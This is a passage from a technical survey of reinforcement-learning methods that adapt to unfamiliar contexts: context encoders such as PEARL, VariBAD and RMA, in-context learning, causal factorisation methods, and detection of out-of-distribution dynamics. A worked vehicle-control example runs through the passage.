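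At test time the agent uses posterior sampling. It draws one z from its belief, acts on it for a whole episode, adds that episode to its evidence and draws again. A PEARL driver might draw a z that stands for c = 0.7, brake accordingly until the episode ends, and only then revise its guess. The method makes more sense when evidence is rare. If the only reward lies near a hidden goal, the agent can head for one plausible location at a time instead of wandering. A version of PEARL that used a single estimate instead of a distribution could not solve such a task.

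PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods, and its final returns were 50 to 100% higher in five of six test domains. Only one of the six, a walker with randomised physical parameters, changed the dynamics. The others changed the direction, speed or goal, so they provide little evidence about recognising a motor.

If a single push of the vehicle reveals c, the agent has no reason to wait until the end of the episode to infer it. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) updates the belief at every step. A recurrent network takes in the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a mean and a variance for the latent context. During training, a decoder uses samples from this belief to predict every transition and reward of the run, including future ones. The loss combines the decoder's prediction error with a penalty for large changes in the belief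 from one step to the next. The decoder is not needed at test time.

The policy receives the mean and variance of the inferred context, so it can act differently when it is unsure. Training counts the reward the policy collects while it is still identifying the context, so it learns to explore only as much as exploring increases its total reward. A policy that perfectly balances exploring with collecting reward is called Bayes-optimal. Computing one exactly is impossible for all but the smallest problems, so VariBAD learns an approximation.

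Zintgraf and colleagues compare Bayes-optimal exploration with posterior sampling in a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden goal. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the cells systematically. An agent that uses posterior sampling picks a possible goal, walks straight to it and picks another, often crossing cells it has already checked. From the second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent performed as well as an agent that knew the goal. VariBAD did so from the third, and posterior sampling needed six episodes. On four simulated locomotion tasks, PEARL began to do well only in the third episode, while VariBAD adapted within the first. A test that scores only one episode, such as the zero-shot protocol of Kirk and colleagues, would miss most of what PEARL can do.

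In *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) try to make such estimates steadier. They observe that PEARL's estimates can be unstable because they depend on a small amount of recent data, so they train the estimate from recent data to match one computed from a larger store of experience. They also train the encoder so that the distance between two contexts in latent space equals the average difference between their rewards and transitions. For two vehicles, the transition part of that difference is proportional to |c₁ - c₂| times the average size of the pushes. A vehicle with c = 0.6 should therefore be closer in latent space to one with 0.7 than to one with 1.4, which a contrastive loss would not guarantee.

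### Copying a teacher that knows the context

Designers who randomise a simulator know the friction and payload of every simulated robot because they set them. Unlike the encoders above, *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses these known values to train a four-legged robot in two phases.

The first phase trains a teacher, a policy with access to the true context. This context is 17 numbers describing the payload and its position, the strength of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. A small network compresses them into a vector z of eight numbers, and the policy receives z along with the robot's state and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so z comes to contain the information about the context that helps the robot walk.

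A real robot has no access to the 17 numbers, so in the second phase a student network learns to reproduce z from the last 50 steps of states and actions, which cover half a second. Since the simulator supplies the correct z, this is ordinary supervised learning with the loss ‖estimated z - true z‖².

Kumar and colleagues collected the student's training data by letting the policy walk using the student's own estimates, which were poor at first, and pairing the resulting histories with the true z. They repeated this until the estimates stopped improving. If the teacher had done the walking, the student would have seen only smooth walking and would not have learned to interpret a stumble. On the real robot, all weights stay fixed, and the policy acts 100 times a second using the student's latest estimate, which arrives ten times a second.

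They compared several versions in simulation. The context changed at random about once every 100 steps, and its values came from slightly wider ranges than in training.

| What the policy receives | Success rate |
|---|---|
| z from the true context (teacher) | 76.2% |
| z from recent history (student) | 73.5% |
| No z, trained by domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| An estimate of the 17 physical numbers | 56.5% |

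Half a second of history thus recovered about four-fifths of the teacher's advantage over domain randomisation. This result is more encouraging for inference than the drone experiments of Ferede and colleagues, who gave their network the true parameters and saw no clear improvement. An estimate can help more when the best actions differ more between contexts, and a walking robot with a changing payload may gain more from knowing its context than a drone does.

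In the last row of the table, estimating the physical properties themselves did worse than not estimating anything. Kumar and colleagues explain that different properties can have identical effects. In the vehicle, c might be the motor's strength divided by the vehicle's mass. Doubling both leaves every velocity reading unchanged, so driving can't reveal either one, but the driver needs only their ratio. A student that copies z doesn't have to estimate the two separately.

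The real robot carried up to 12 kg, equal to its own weight, and crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. Parts of the estimated z shifted when its feet began to slip and stayed shifted while the ground was slippery, even after its gait had recovered. With the student switched off, the robot rarely fell under heavy loads but didn't move forward. These indoor comparisons used only five trials per method. The approach also needs a simulator whose designers anticipated which properties matter, whereas PEARL and VariBAD can learn from experience without anyone specifying the context.

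### Adapting through memory alone

In-context reinforcement learning does not need a separate encoder. A single sequence model receives the history of states, actions and rewards and outputs the next action. Its basic training signal is the return across many contexts. An agent that works out its context early collects more reward, so training favours networks whose memory tracks the context, although nobody specifies what that memory should contain.

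RL², an early version from 2016, used a recurrent network. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that removing the decoder and its associated loss from VariBAD gives RL². Later methods such as AMAGO use transformers, the type of network behind language models, which can directly access any part of a long history.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent works after training. Its weights are frozen, and its input is the current state plus a history of all earlier episodes in the same task and the current episode so far. A well-trained model driving the vehicle would push by roughly -v/c, but its designers could not identify a number inside it as the estimate of c.

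The older comparisons favour a separate encoder. RL² did worse than VariBAD on one of the four locomotion tasks, and it learned more slowly and less steadily. Kumar and colleagues tried a policy that took the history directly, and got unnatural gaits and poor performance. However, the case against relying on memory alone is weaker than these comparisons suggest, because the experiments used small networks and some of RL²'s poor reputation may be due to how people trained it. Rakelly and colleagues found that RL² did much better than earlier papers had reported, possibly because they used a newer learning algorithm and better settings.

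Kwon and colleagues address a different problem with implicit inference. In their tasks, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has a cost budget for the episode. A frozen policy may choose actions that will exceed the remaining budget even when it receives that budget as an input. They therefore train a latent summary of the history and several networks that use it to predict an action's total future cost. At test time, a "shield" compares the highest prediction, Q, with the remaining budget, B. If Q is larger, the shield multiplies the action's weight by exp(B - Q), so an action predicted to overspend by 2 units keeps about 14% of its weight. The same action can lose weight in one context and not in another, because the prediction depends on the history.

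After a short period of gathering experience, the shielded agent earned higher returns than a strong unshielded agent in four of five benchmarks, and its average cost was the same or lower in all five. The shield relies on its predictions, and errors in them weaken the theoretical guarantee. This work brings in-context learning somewhat closer to the earlier designs by giving the agent an explicit summary of its situation that other components can use.

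### Why the agent's own actions matter

A vehicle that coasts reveals nothing about its motor. With a = 0, the sum of a² is zero and the least-squares formula has no answer. More generally, the same four steps can produce very different amounts of evidence:

| Pushes over four steps | Sum of a² | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no estimate |
| 0.1 each | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| a = -v, starting at v = 1 with c = 1 | about 1.03 | about 0.1 |
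| 1 each | 4 | 0.05 |

A standard error of 0.5 is too large to be useful when c can only lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The third row shows that good driving can produce little evidence about c. The first push stops the vehicle and the later ones only correct for noise, so nearly all the evidence comes from the first push. A better encoder would not help, because the history doesn't contain the missing information.

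An encoder can also depend on the policy that gathered its data. Suppose the training records pair weak motors with a policy that pushes hard, and strong motors with one that pushes gently. The encoder could then guess c from the size of the pushes alone, and it would be wrong once a different policy took over. The risk is greatest with stored data. Nakhaei and colleagues built their datasets by training a separate agent for each task, which could let an encoder identify the task from the agent's behaviour.

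Experiments with PEARL show how much the source of the data can matter. The policy can learn from all past experience, but performance dropped significantly when Rakelly and colleagues also gave the encoder all of it. The older data came from earlier policies, whereas at test time the encoder would receive data from the current one. They therefore gave the encoder only recent data and trained the policy on all past experience.

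Researchers also disagree about whether the policy's learning signal should shape the encoder. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that it should, and its jointly trained encoder outperformed earlier context-learning methods in new simulated contexts. Zintgraf and colleagues found that this was usually unnecessary and that training was considerably faster without it. Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it does harm, because it ties the context estimate to whatever the policy currently does and passes the noise of reinforcement learning on to the encoder.

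The CRAFT method leaves actions out of the encoder's input. A transformer processes the sequence of states and the sequence of rewards, combines the two, and outputs a Gaussian belief over a context vector of five numbers. The encoder learns by predicting the next reward, and in one version also the next state. The policy trains separately and takes the belief as an input. Because the encoder doesn't need actions, it could also learn from videos or human demonstrations that don't record them.

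Soufi Enavati and colleagues tested CRAFT on simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening doors and inserting pegs. On the ten training tasks, it succeeded in 69% of attempts, compared with 45% for VariBAD and 66% for SDVT, an extension of VariBAD. SDVT did better on five entirely different tasks. CRAFT both replaces VariBAD's recurrent network with a transformer and drops the actions, so these results can't show which change helped.

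They say an encoder can do without actions if the history is long enough and past states predict the next state and reward about as well without the action as with it. They consider this safe for their robot arm, where a reliable low-level controller carries out each command and success depends on the outcome. The vehicle doesn't meet the condition, since a change in velocity of -0.5 could come from a normal motor and a push of -0.5, or from a weak motor and a push of -1. An encoder without the actions could still infer c if it had learned that the driver always follows a = -v, because the velocity is then multiplied by 1 - c at each step. But its estimate would then depend on the policy more than before. If the driver adapted perfectly, every vehicle would stop after one step, and the velocities would be the same whatever the motor.

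## Learning the causes that make up a context

A context encoder usually produces a vector in which no single part represents friction or payload. Biedenkapp criticises the field for treating context as monolithic. Researchers who favour a causal approach want to separate the causes of a context, because they think a new context is usually a new setting of familiar causes. Suppose a robot has carried heavy loads over dry ground and light loads over wet ground, but never heavy loads over wet ground. If it has learned the separate effects of weight and wet ground, it should be able to work out their combined effect.

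The argument depends on causal mechanisms staying the same from one environment to the next, which da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call causal invariance. A policy that relies only on causes should then keep working when other correlations no longer hold. Their example of such a correlation is a self-driving car trained in sunny California that learns that a blue sky means safety. The argument also depends on few things changing at once. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, expect most differences between environments to come from a few variables, which would leave an agent little to re-estimate. A theorem also shows that sufficiently robust agents must learn causal models.

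### Strength, mass and colour

Suppose the vehicle's response c is the strength of its motor divided by its mass. The agent trains on three vehicles and then meets a fourth.

| Motor strength | Mass | Response c | Seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | no |

An agent that has memorised one response per vehicle has no response for the new vehicle in the last row. An agent that represents strength and mass separately can predict the new vehicle's c by comparing the training vehicles. The stronger motor multiplied c by 1.5, and the doubled mass halved it, so the new vehicle should have c = 1 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. From v = 1, the agent can order a = -1/0.75 ≈ -1.33 and stop in one step, without a trial push.

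The agent also has to know how the effects combine. If it assumed that they add, the gain of 0.5 and the loss of 0.5 would cancel, and it would predict c = 1 instead of 0.75. It needs some way to identify its motor and load, such as a model number and a weighbridge, because it can learn only their ratio from driving. An ordinary encoder would get close to 0.75 after a push or two, since that value lies well inside the training range, but the factored agent gets the first push right. This advantage would matter more if a bad first push were dangerous, or if there were many causes. Ten properties with three settings each make 59,049 combinations, but the agent would have only 30 settings to learn about.

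Relying on a feature that merely accompanies a cause can be worse than not knowing the context. Suppose all motors have strength 1, and in training all the heavy vehicles were red and none of the light ones were. The agent may learn that red means c = 0.5, because colour is easy to see and always predicted c correctly in training. If it then meets a light red vehicle with c = 1, it chooses a = -v/0.5 = -2v, and the next velocity is v - 2v = -v. A vehicle that starts at velocity 1 therefore alternates between 1 and -1 forever, whereas the fixed rule a = -v would have stopped it in one step. The agent could detect the mistake after its first push, because a push of -2 changed the velocity by -2 instead of the expected -1. It therefore fails only if it trusts the colour and ignores how the vehicle responds.

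### Finding the factors behind the observations

The vehicle's causes came with names. A robot with a camera receives only pixels, and has to discover what varies behind them. Eghbal-zadeh, Henkel and Widmer (2021), in *Context-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Learning of Context Variables*, start from an assumption about how such observations arise, in three steps:

1. The world draws a context at random.
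2. The context determines the probabilities of a set of factors, such as the shape, size or density of objects.
3. Given these factors, the environment produces each next observation from the current observation and the agent's action.

Their agent, CARLA, tries to reverse this process. It has two parallel networks. The context network first uses the encoder of a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses each observation into a few numbers and learns by reconstructing the observation from them. A training penalty encourages the numbers to vary independently, in the hope that each will correspond to one factor. A recurrent module then uses the sequence of factors to estimate the context. The representation network learns other features of the observations that help the agent act. The policy receives the output of both networks.

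The autoencoder trains on randomly chosen past observations, while the recurrent module, the representation network and the policy learn together from reward. The factors don't have to change whenever the policy does, but the context estimate still depends on what is useful to the policy. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues presented CARLA at a workshop on pre-registration, which means setting out the hypothesis and experimental protocol in advance. Their results supported the hypothesis.

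The same three researchers explicitly targeted unseen contexts in *Learning to Infer Unseen Contexts in Causal Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2021), also a workshop paper. They argue that an agent must not only recognise old contexts but also reason about how a context is constructed and which causal factors produce it. They proposed a task to test this in an environment called *Contextual-Gridworld*. They also added a Contextual Attention Module to the agent, which lets it use separated features as the factors of the context. Attention in a neural network means giving some inputs more weight than others. Agents without causal reasoning failed to generalise to unseen contexts, and agents with the module did better.

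This early evidence comes from a grid world, and it is more useful for stating the problem than for proving that the solution works on robots. Independence is also weak evidence about causes. *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020) notes that earlier theory had shown that unsupervised methods cannot separate factors without building in further assumptions.

### Keeping what predicts in every environment

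Comparing environments provides a stronger clue. Suppose two depots have vehicles with a mass of 1 or 2, and all motors have strength 1. In the first depot, 90% of red vehicles are heavy, and in the second, 60%. The response c averages 0.55 for red vehicles in the first depot and 0.7 in the second, but it is 0.5 for heavy vehicles in both. A rule based on mass holds in both depots, while one based on colour has to change between them, so the agent should discard colour.

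Statisticians call this method invariant causal prediction. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applied it to reinforcement learning. The hidden states of a block MDP have the same dynamics and rewards in every environment but may produce different observations. This describes a change of camera angle or wall colour, but not a change of payload unless the agent can observe the payload as part of the state. The method therefore covers only some of the contexts that matter to a robot.

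Their theorem shows that the agent should keep the observed variables that directly determine the reward, those that influence these variables at the next step, and so on back through the chain of causes. In the pole-balancing task, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the agent must also keep their velocities, because these determine the next position and angle. Together, these variables are enough to predict rewards and transitions in every environment of the family, including unseen ones.

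The guarantee has three conditions:

- Each observation must come from only one hidden state, so the agent never sees the same thing in two different situations.
- Once the agent knows all the current variables, one variable's next value must give no further information about another's.
- Each environment must arise from an intervention on a single observed variable, meaning an outside change to its value or its distribution.

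To find the variables from data, the algorithm first searches for predictors whose relation to the reward stays the same in all training environments. It then treats each of these predictors as a new target and repeats the search until it finds no new ones. With high probability this returns exactly the right variables, provided the relationships are linear and the training environments differ in enough ways to expose the false predictors. For example, if all the heavy vehicles and none of the light ones were red in both depots, the search could not distinguish colour from mass. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

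Zhang and colleagues tested the linear algorithm on a problem with three variables, one of which had no influence on the others. After training in three environments, the algorithm dropped that variable. A predictor using the remaining two had no error when the dropped variable took new values, while one using all three could make arbitrarily large errors.

For images, they instead trained a neural network to split each observation into shared features and features specific to the environment. They trained a classifier to predict the environment from the shared features, and trained the encoder to make the classifier fail. On a simulated cheetah with new background colours, this gave better predictions than pooling the data from the two training environments. With only one training environment, the network had no way to separate the cheetah from the background. When it imitated an expert,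 new camera angles still increased its errors, but more slowly than they did for the alternatives. The exact guarantee does not cover this version. A looser bound does, but it grows with the distance between the hidden states visited in training and in the test, and Zhang and colleagues say its requirements are hard to guarantee in practice.

### Re-estimating only what changed

Invariant prediction discards what differs between environments. Huang and colleagues object that what the environments share may shrink as more are added, and that what varies can be useful. A driver who used only what all vehicles have in common would have to ignore c. Their method, AdaRL, keeps the part that varies but makes it small and records where it acts.

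For a state with several variables, AdaRL models the next value of variable i as

s_i' = f_i(m_i ⊙ s, n_i·a, p_i ⊙ θ, noise)

where θ is a short list of change factors, each constant within an environment. The masks m_i, n_i and p_i contain only zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A one in p_i means that a particular change factor affects variable i, and a zero means that it does not. The functions and masks are the same in all environments, so every difference between environments has to appear in θ. There are similar equations for rewards and observations.

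For the vehicle, the learned function would be v' = v + θ·a, with θ = c. If cabin temperature were added as a second variable, the masks would show no arrow from it to the velocity or the reward, even though it may vary greatly between vehicles. AdaRL traces the arrows back from the reward and gives the policy only the states and change factors it reaches this way. If only the observations change, for example because the cart in the pole-balancing task has a new colour, the best policy on the underlying states stays the same.

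AdaRL learns the model from data that a random policy collects in the training environments. Its loss penalises unnecessary arrows and unnecessary differences in θ between environments. It then trains one policy that takes θ as an input. In a new environment, the agent records a few runs, estimates θ from them and applies the policy with all other weights frozen. The agent updates only the few numbers in θ, but this still isn't zero-shot by the strict rules of Kirk and colleagues.

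Huang and colleagues tested this on the pole-balancing cart, with 50 samples from each new environment. These are average scores over 30 runs:

| What changed | One policy from pooled data | PEARL | AdaRL without masks | AdaRL | Policy trained in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, inside the training range | 1,099 | 1,647 | 1,941 | 2,218 | 2,486 |
| Gravity, outside it | 205 | 435 | 440 | 508 | 694 |
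| Gravity and cart mass, inside | 365 | 1,261 | 1,157 | 1,428 | 1,984 |
| Gravity and cart mass, outside | 337 | 544 | 596 | 689 | 939 |

Most of the gain over the pooled policy comes from having any estimate of the context. The masks add another 14 to 23% in these four cases, and they add the most when gravity and mass both change within the range. In that case, adding the masks raised AdaRL's score from below PEARL's to above it. The causal argument predicts this, but scores varied so much between runs (by nearly 1,000 points in the first row) that small differences mean little.

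Huang and colleagues also proved that the arrows in the causal graph can be recovered from data when the agent observes the full state. The proof assumes that the independences in the data match those in the graph, which rules out cases where two effects cancel exactly. The variable that a change acts on can be identified without observing the change factor itself.

### Adding a cause that was missing

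AdaRL can give a known cause a new value, but it can't add a cause. For example, if a vehicle's motor responds one step late, v' depends on the previous push. No value of c explains the vehicle's readings, because the model has no variable for that push. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to such cases with a method called CSR.

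When a new task arrives, CSR first re-estimates only the change factors. It then measures the model's error in predicting the next observation. If the error is below the level reached at the end of training on the first task, the old causes are enough and the agent can reuse its policy. A vehicle with c = 4 would pass this test, since the model needs only one new number to describe it. If the error stays too high, CSR adds new state variables, learns how they connect to the old ones, and fine-tunes the policy. It also removes variables that the current task doesn't need, but keeps them available for later tasks.

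The number of variables to add is a guess. Yang and colleagues tried a random number, a fixed number with later pruning, and a search that rewards improvements in prediction. The search gave the best results but took a lot of computing time, because each attempt requires training a larger model.

The experiments tested CSR on a sequence of four pole-balancing tasks. The first was the standard task, the second had a different cart mass and gravity, the third had friction that varied along the track, and the fourth gave the agent new forces to apply. The maximum score is 500. Dreamer, in the first row, plans with a world model but has no causal structure.

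| Method | New mass and gravity | Friction added | New forces added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 398 | 312 | 356 |
| AdaRL | 468 | 410 | 408 |
| CSR | 500 | 500 | 500 |

CSR needed 2,000 steps to adapt to the second task, 4,000 for the third and 10,000 for the fourth, compared with 50,000 to learn the first. The fairest comparison with AdaRL is on the task with new mass and gravity, which AdaRL also solved but in 4,000 steps. AdaRL was at a disadvantage when friction appeared, because it cannot add a variable. The experimenters had also painted stretches of track with different friction in different colours, so colour reliably indicated friction here, unlike on the red vehicle. CSR also had the highest average scores in five Atari games that Yang and colleagues selected from a set of 26, and it learned faster with the causal masks than without them.

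These results concern relearning from modest amounts of data, not acting well immediately in an unseen context. CSR also assumes that the change factors stay constant during a task, so it has no separate way to track changes within one, such as a motor gradually overheating.

### Finding causes by experiment

All these methods are limited to what the agent's actions happen to reveal. Sontakke and colleagues instead reward the agent for finding actions that isolate one cause. If a robot pushes a block and the block doesn't move, the block may be heavy or the floor may be rough. If the robot lifts the block, floor friction no longer matters, and the result depends on the block's mass.

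To find such actions without knowing the causes in advance, the agent tries the same sequence of actions in every training environment and compares the outcomes. Its reward, called causal curiosity, is

-L(O | M)

where O is the set of recorded outcomes, M is a simple model that sorts them into two groups, and L is the length of the shortest description of the outcomes using that model. Outcomes that form two tight groups have a short description. Sontakke and colleagues reason that fewer causes produce simpler outcomes, so this reward should favour actions whose result depends on a single cause.

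The agent then labels each environment by its group, for example light or heavy. Within each group, it looks for an action that splits the blocks by something else, such as size. The agent can't set a block's mass as a human experimenter could, so it tries to hold mass constant by comparing only blocks with the same label.

A simulated three-fingered robot learned to test the mass of blocks by grasping and lifting them, in some training runs using a wall for support. When it could observe only horizontal position, it tested mass by pushing instead. It learned to distinguish cubes from spheres by pushing them gently, which made the spheres roll.

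Sontakke and colleagues then gave the labels to a policy that had to place and orient blocks, including blocks with unseen masses, sizes and combinations of the two. This policy clearly outperformed one trained on the same blocks without labels, and its advantage grew when size varied as well as mass. The result supports the claim that knowing the factors helps with unseen combinations. It doesn't show that the benefit came from separating the factors, because the comparison didn't include a policy with an ordinary encoder such as VariBAD's.

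Each label has only two values, so a vehicle with c = 0.75 might get the same label as one with c = 0.5. The agent also has to run its experiments before it starts the task, and even then it can't identify some causes. To separate the vehicle's strength from its mass, for example, it would need an experiment other than pushing, such as parking on a weighbridge with the motor off.

### Giving each factor its own dimension

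An agent that learns from stored records can't run experiments, and the records may mislead it about what its actions do. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) represents the contextual MDP as a causal graph in which the hidden context influences both the next state and the reward. If whoever collected the data knew the context, the graph also has an arrow from the context to the action. The context is then a confounder, a common cause of action and outcome that can create a misleading association between them.

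Suppose half the vehicles have c = 0.5 and half have c = 1, and expert drivers stop each one from v = 1 in a single step. They push by -2 in the weak vehicles and by -1 in the strong ones. In the records, both pushes lead to a velocity of 0, so the size of the push appears to make no difference. But an agent that applied -2 in a randomly chosen vehicle would get 0 half the time and -1 the other half, an average of -0.5. In causal notation, E[v' | a = -2] is 0, while E[v' | do(a = -2)] is -0.5, where "do" means that someone sets the action regardless of the context.

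Confounding can also link the parts of a context to each other, as colour was linked to mass. *CausalCOMRL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found that context encoders trained on stored data often pick up such false correlations, which can hurt the policy when the confounders differ in a new task. Its method learns a causal representation of the task's components. According to *CATAL* (Cong, Yu and Lan, 2026), this method needs someone to label the factors in the training data. CATAL requires only that the tasks are known to differ.

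CATAL trains an encoder so that each dimension of the context estimate corresponds to one factor. Its loss has three parts. One penalises statistical dependence between dimensions. Another compares the estimates z and z̃ from two recorded steps and penalises

average over i of (1 - I_i)·(z_i - z̃_i)²

where I_i is near 1 if factor i seems to have changed between them and near 0 if it seems not to have. A dimension should therefore stay still when its factor does. Since nobody has labelled the changes, CATAL infers I_i from the size of the difference between the estimates in that dimension. Small differences count as noise and training removes them, while large ones count as real changes and survive. The last part replaces the dimensions that seem unchanged with the average of the two estimates, and trains a decoder to predict the next state and reward from the result. The dimensions that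 do change must therefore contain enough information about the differences between tasks.

This step is somewhat circular because it uses the estimates to decide how to correct them, and Cong and colleagues call it a heuristic. They also prove that, under certain conditions, each dimension matches one true factor, although the order and scale of the dimensions are arbitrary. Two of these conditions are easy to check on the vehicle.

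A learner cannot identify a factor that never changes across the training tasks, or separate factors that always change together. The training pairs of strength and mass in the earlier example avoid both problems, because going from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1) changes only the strength and going to (1, 2) instead changes only the mass. Training on just (1, 1) and (1.5, 2) would not be enough, because strength and mass change together.

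CATAL's theorem also requires that the recorded steps determine the factors. Velocities, pushes and rewards don't determine the vehicle's strength and mass, so the theorem would not apply to such records, however many vehicles CATAL trained on.

Cong and colleagues tested CATAL on four simulated robots while varying mass, damping, friction and inertia, with 20 training tasks and 20 test tasks for each robot. One test used new combinations of values seen in training. For example, an agent might train with normal mass and 0.3 times normal friction, and with 1.2 times normal mass and 0.5 times normal friction. It would then be tested with normal mass and 0.5 times normal friction. CATAL earned higher returns than four other context encoders on all four robots. This is fairly direct evidence for the causal argument, although the agent received recorded data from each new task before acting.

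CATAL was also the best method on new values inside and outside the training range. On the simulated hopper, it averaged 290 inside the range and 244 outside, compared with 262 and 213 for CORRO, the strongest of the other methods on that robot. Both scores fell by nearly the same amount outside the range, so CATAL's lead there was only slightly larger than inside it. On the hopper's in-range tasks, removing one part of CATAL's loss sometimes gave worse results than removing all three. This suggests that the parts depend on each other and that a partly separated estimate can be worse than an ordinary one.

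## Detecting an unfamiliar context, then stopping, asking or relearning

A fixed rule and a context encoder both keep working as usual when the vehicle is unlike any in training, even if the results are useless. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection adds a component that compares current experience with training and raises an alarm when they no longer match.

Danesh and Fern (2021) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* that mechanical wear, weather and other actors can change an environment in ways that designers can't foresee. Preparing a controller for a list of expected variations is therefore not enough. A detector needs only a record of normal operation, not a list of variations. An alarm also lets the agent switch to an easier task. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that parks at the side of the road in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution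 Detection for Reinforcement Learning*.

A detector can raise an alarm for several reasons. Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish sensory anomalies, which corrupt the agent's observations, from semantic anomalies, which change the dynamics. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, add a third cause, states that the agent rarely visited in training. An ordinary vehicle moving at v = 20 is not a new context, but a policy trained near v = 1 may be as unreliable there as in a new context.

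### How soon the vehicle could raise an alarm

The strongest motor in training had c = 1.5. Suppose the driver's model assumes this value, but the motor has c = 2. Each push of size 1 then changes the velocity by 0.5 more than the model predicts. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the error is five standard deviations, and the driver can raise an alarm at once.

With c = 1.55 the error is only 0.05 per unit push, half a noise deviation, and the driver has to average over many pushes. After n unit pushes, the average error has a standard error of 0.1/√n. It reaches three standard errors when

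0.05 = 3 × 0.1/√n, which gives n = 36.

The table compares each motor with the nearest one in the training range.

| True c | Error per unit push | Error in noise deviations | Unit pushes needed to reach three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 36 |
| 1.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| -1 | 1.5 | 15 | 1 |

Even after 36 pushes, noise would keep the average below the threshold about half the time. The delay does little harm, because the rule a = -v still removes 45% of the error per step at c = 1.55. Gentle pushes are a bigger problem because they reveal little about the motor. With c = 2 and a push of 0.1, the error is again only 0.05.

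The threshold also determines how often a healthy vehicle gives a false alarm. Normal noise exceeds three standard deviations about once in 370 readings. At 20 readings a second, a driver who checked each one separately would get a false alarm roughly every 18 seconds.

### Four signals

The vehicle's alarm uses prediction error. For machines without a known equation, Danesh and Fern trained an ensemble of five recurrent networks to predict the next observation. Each network produces eight sampled predictions ô, and the anomaly score at time t is their average distance from the actual observation o:

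A_t = (1/40) · sum over i of |o_t - ô_t,i|

Danesh and Fern judged the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Using five networks instead of one raised the AUROC on a simulated walker from 0.78 to 0.85. Changed dynamics were harder to detect than faulty sensors. On a four-legged "ant", AUROC averaged 0.77 for changed dynamics and 0.96 for faulty sensors across four types of prediction model. The alarms also went off on roughly 10% of normal steps, which they consider far too many for practical use.

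Another signal is disagreement among the models. If e models predict next states f₁(s, a), ..., f_e(s, a) with average f̄(s, a), one can measure it by

D(s, a) = (1/e) · sum over i of ‖f_i(s, a) - f̄(s, a)‖²

Disagreement between models can be measured before the outcome is known, so it can warn the agent before it acts. But it can completely miss a change in dynamics. Five models trained on vehicles with c = 1 all predict that a push of -1 from v = 1 will stop the vehicle. Their predictions agree just as closely when the motor is reversed, because the speed and the push are both familiar. Prashant and colleagues make the same objection to uncertainty estimates in general, which can be low for a transition that no longer holds.

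A third option is to raise an alarm when an input x has low density under the training data, meaning that -log p(x) exceeds a threshold. Here p is the density of the training data, and x may be a state, a whole transition or a stretch of recent readings. Estimating p directly is hard for a robot with many sensors, so detectors often use a substitute such as an isolation forest, which splits the training data at random values until each point is separated from the rest. Unusual points need fewer splits, so a short path through the trees indicates low density.

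Any of these scores can accumulate over time. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method, which dates from 1954, keeps a running total

S_t = max(0, S_{t-1} + A_t - Ā)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold τ. Here Ā is the average score under familiar conditions. Ordinary fluctuations cancel out or reset the total to zero, while a small but persistent excess keeps adding to it.

How much this helps depends on whether the detector keeps the direction of each error when it adds them up. The figure of 36 pushes for c = 1.55 assumes that the driver divides each error by the push, which preserves its direction. An absolute error discards the direction, and its average rises only from 0.080 to 0.090 when c goes from 1.5 to 1.55, so reaching three standard errors would take about 340 pushes. Danesh and Fern's score uses absolute errors, which is convenient when the direction of the change is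 unknown but loses evidence about weak changes.

### From 794 features to two

Nasvytis and colleagues thought prediction error had a further weakness. A detector that checks single transitions may miss a pattern that spans several steps if each error is small. For example, a smudge on a camera lens distorts one reading after another in the same way. Earlier tests mostly lacked such patterns because they used noise that was independent from step to step.

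The detector DEXTER examines the last ten readings of each sensor. It computes 794 statistics for this window, such as its median, number of peaks and correlation between successive readings. A separate isolation forest for each state variable turns these statistics into a score, and DEXTER averages the scores. DEXTER+C feeds this average into CUSUM, with the threshold set so that 1% of held-out familiar episodes trigger an alarm.

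To test it, they trained agents under independent noise and then made the noise correlated over time without changing its strength. When the noise affected the observations, DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 settings. PEDM, a leading detector that uses an ensemble's prediction errors, averaged 0.59, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

PEDM did better, however, on large changes in the physics or in the effects of actions. On five severe changes to the pole-balancing cart, it scored between 0.90 and 1.00, and DEXTER between 0.55 and 0.71. A strong fault shows up in a single transition, but DEXTER can't detect it until its window fills with abnormal readings. DEXTER usually did better on minor changes, and Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

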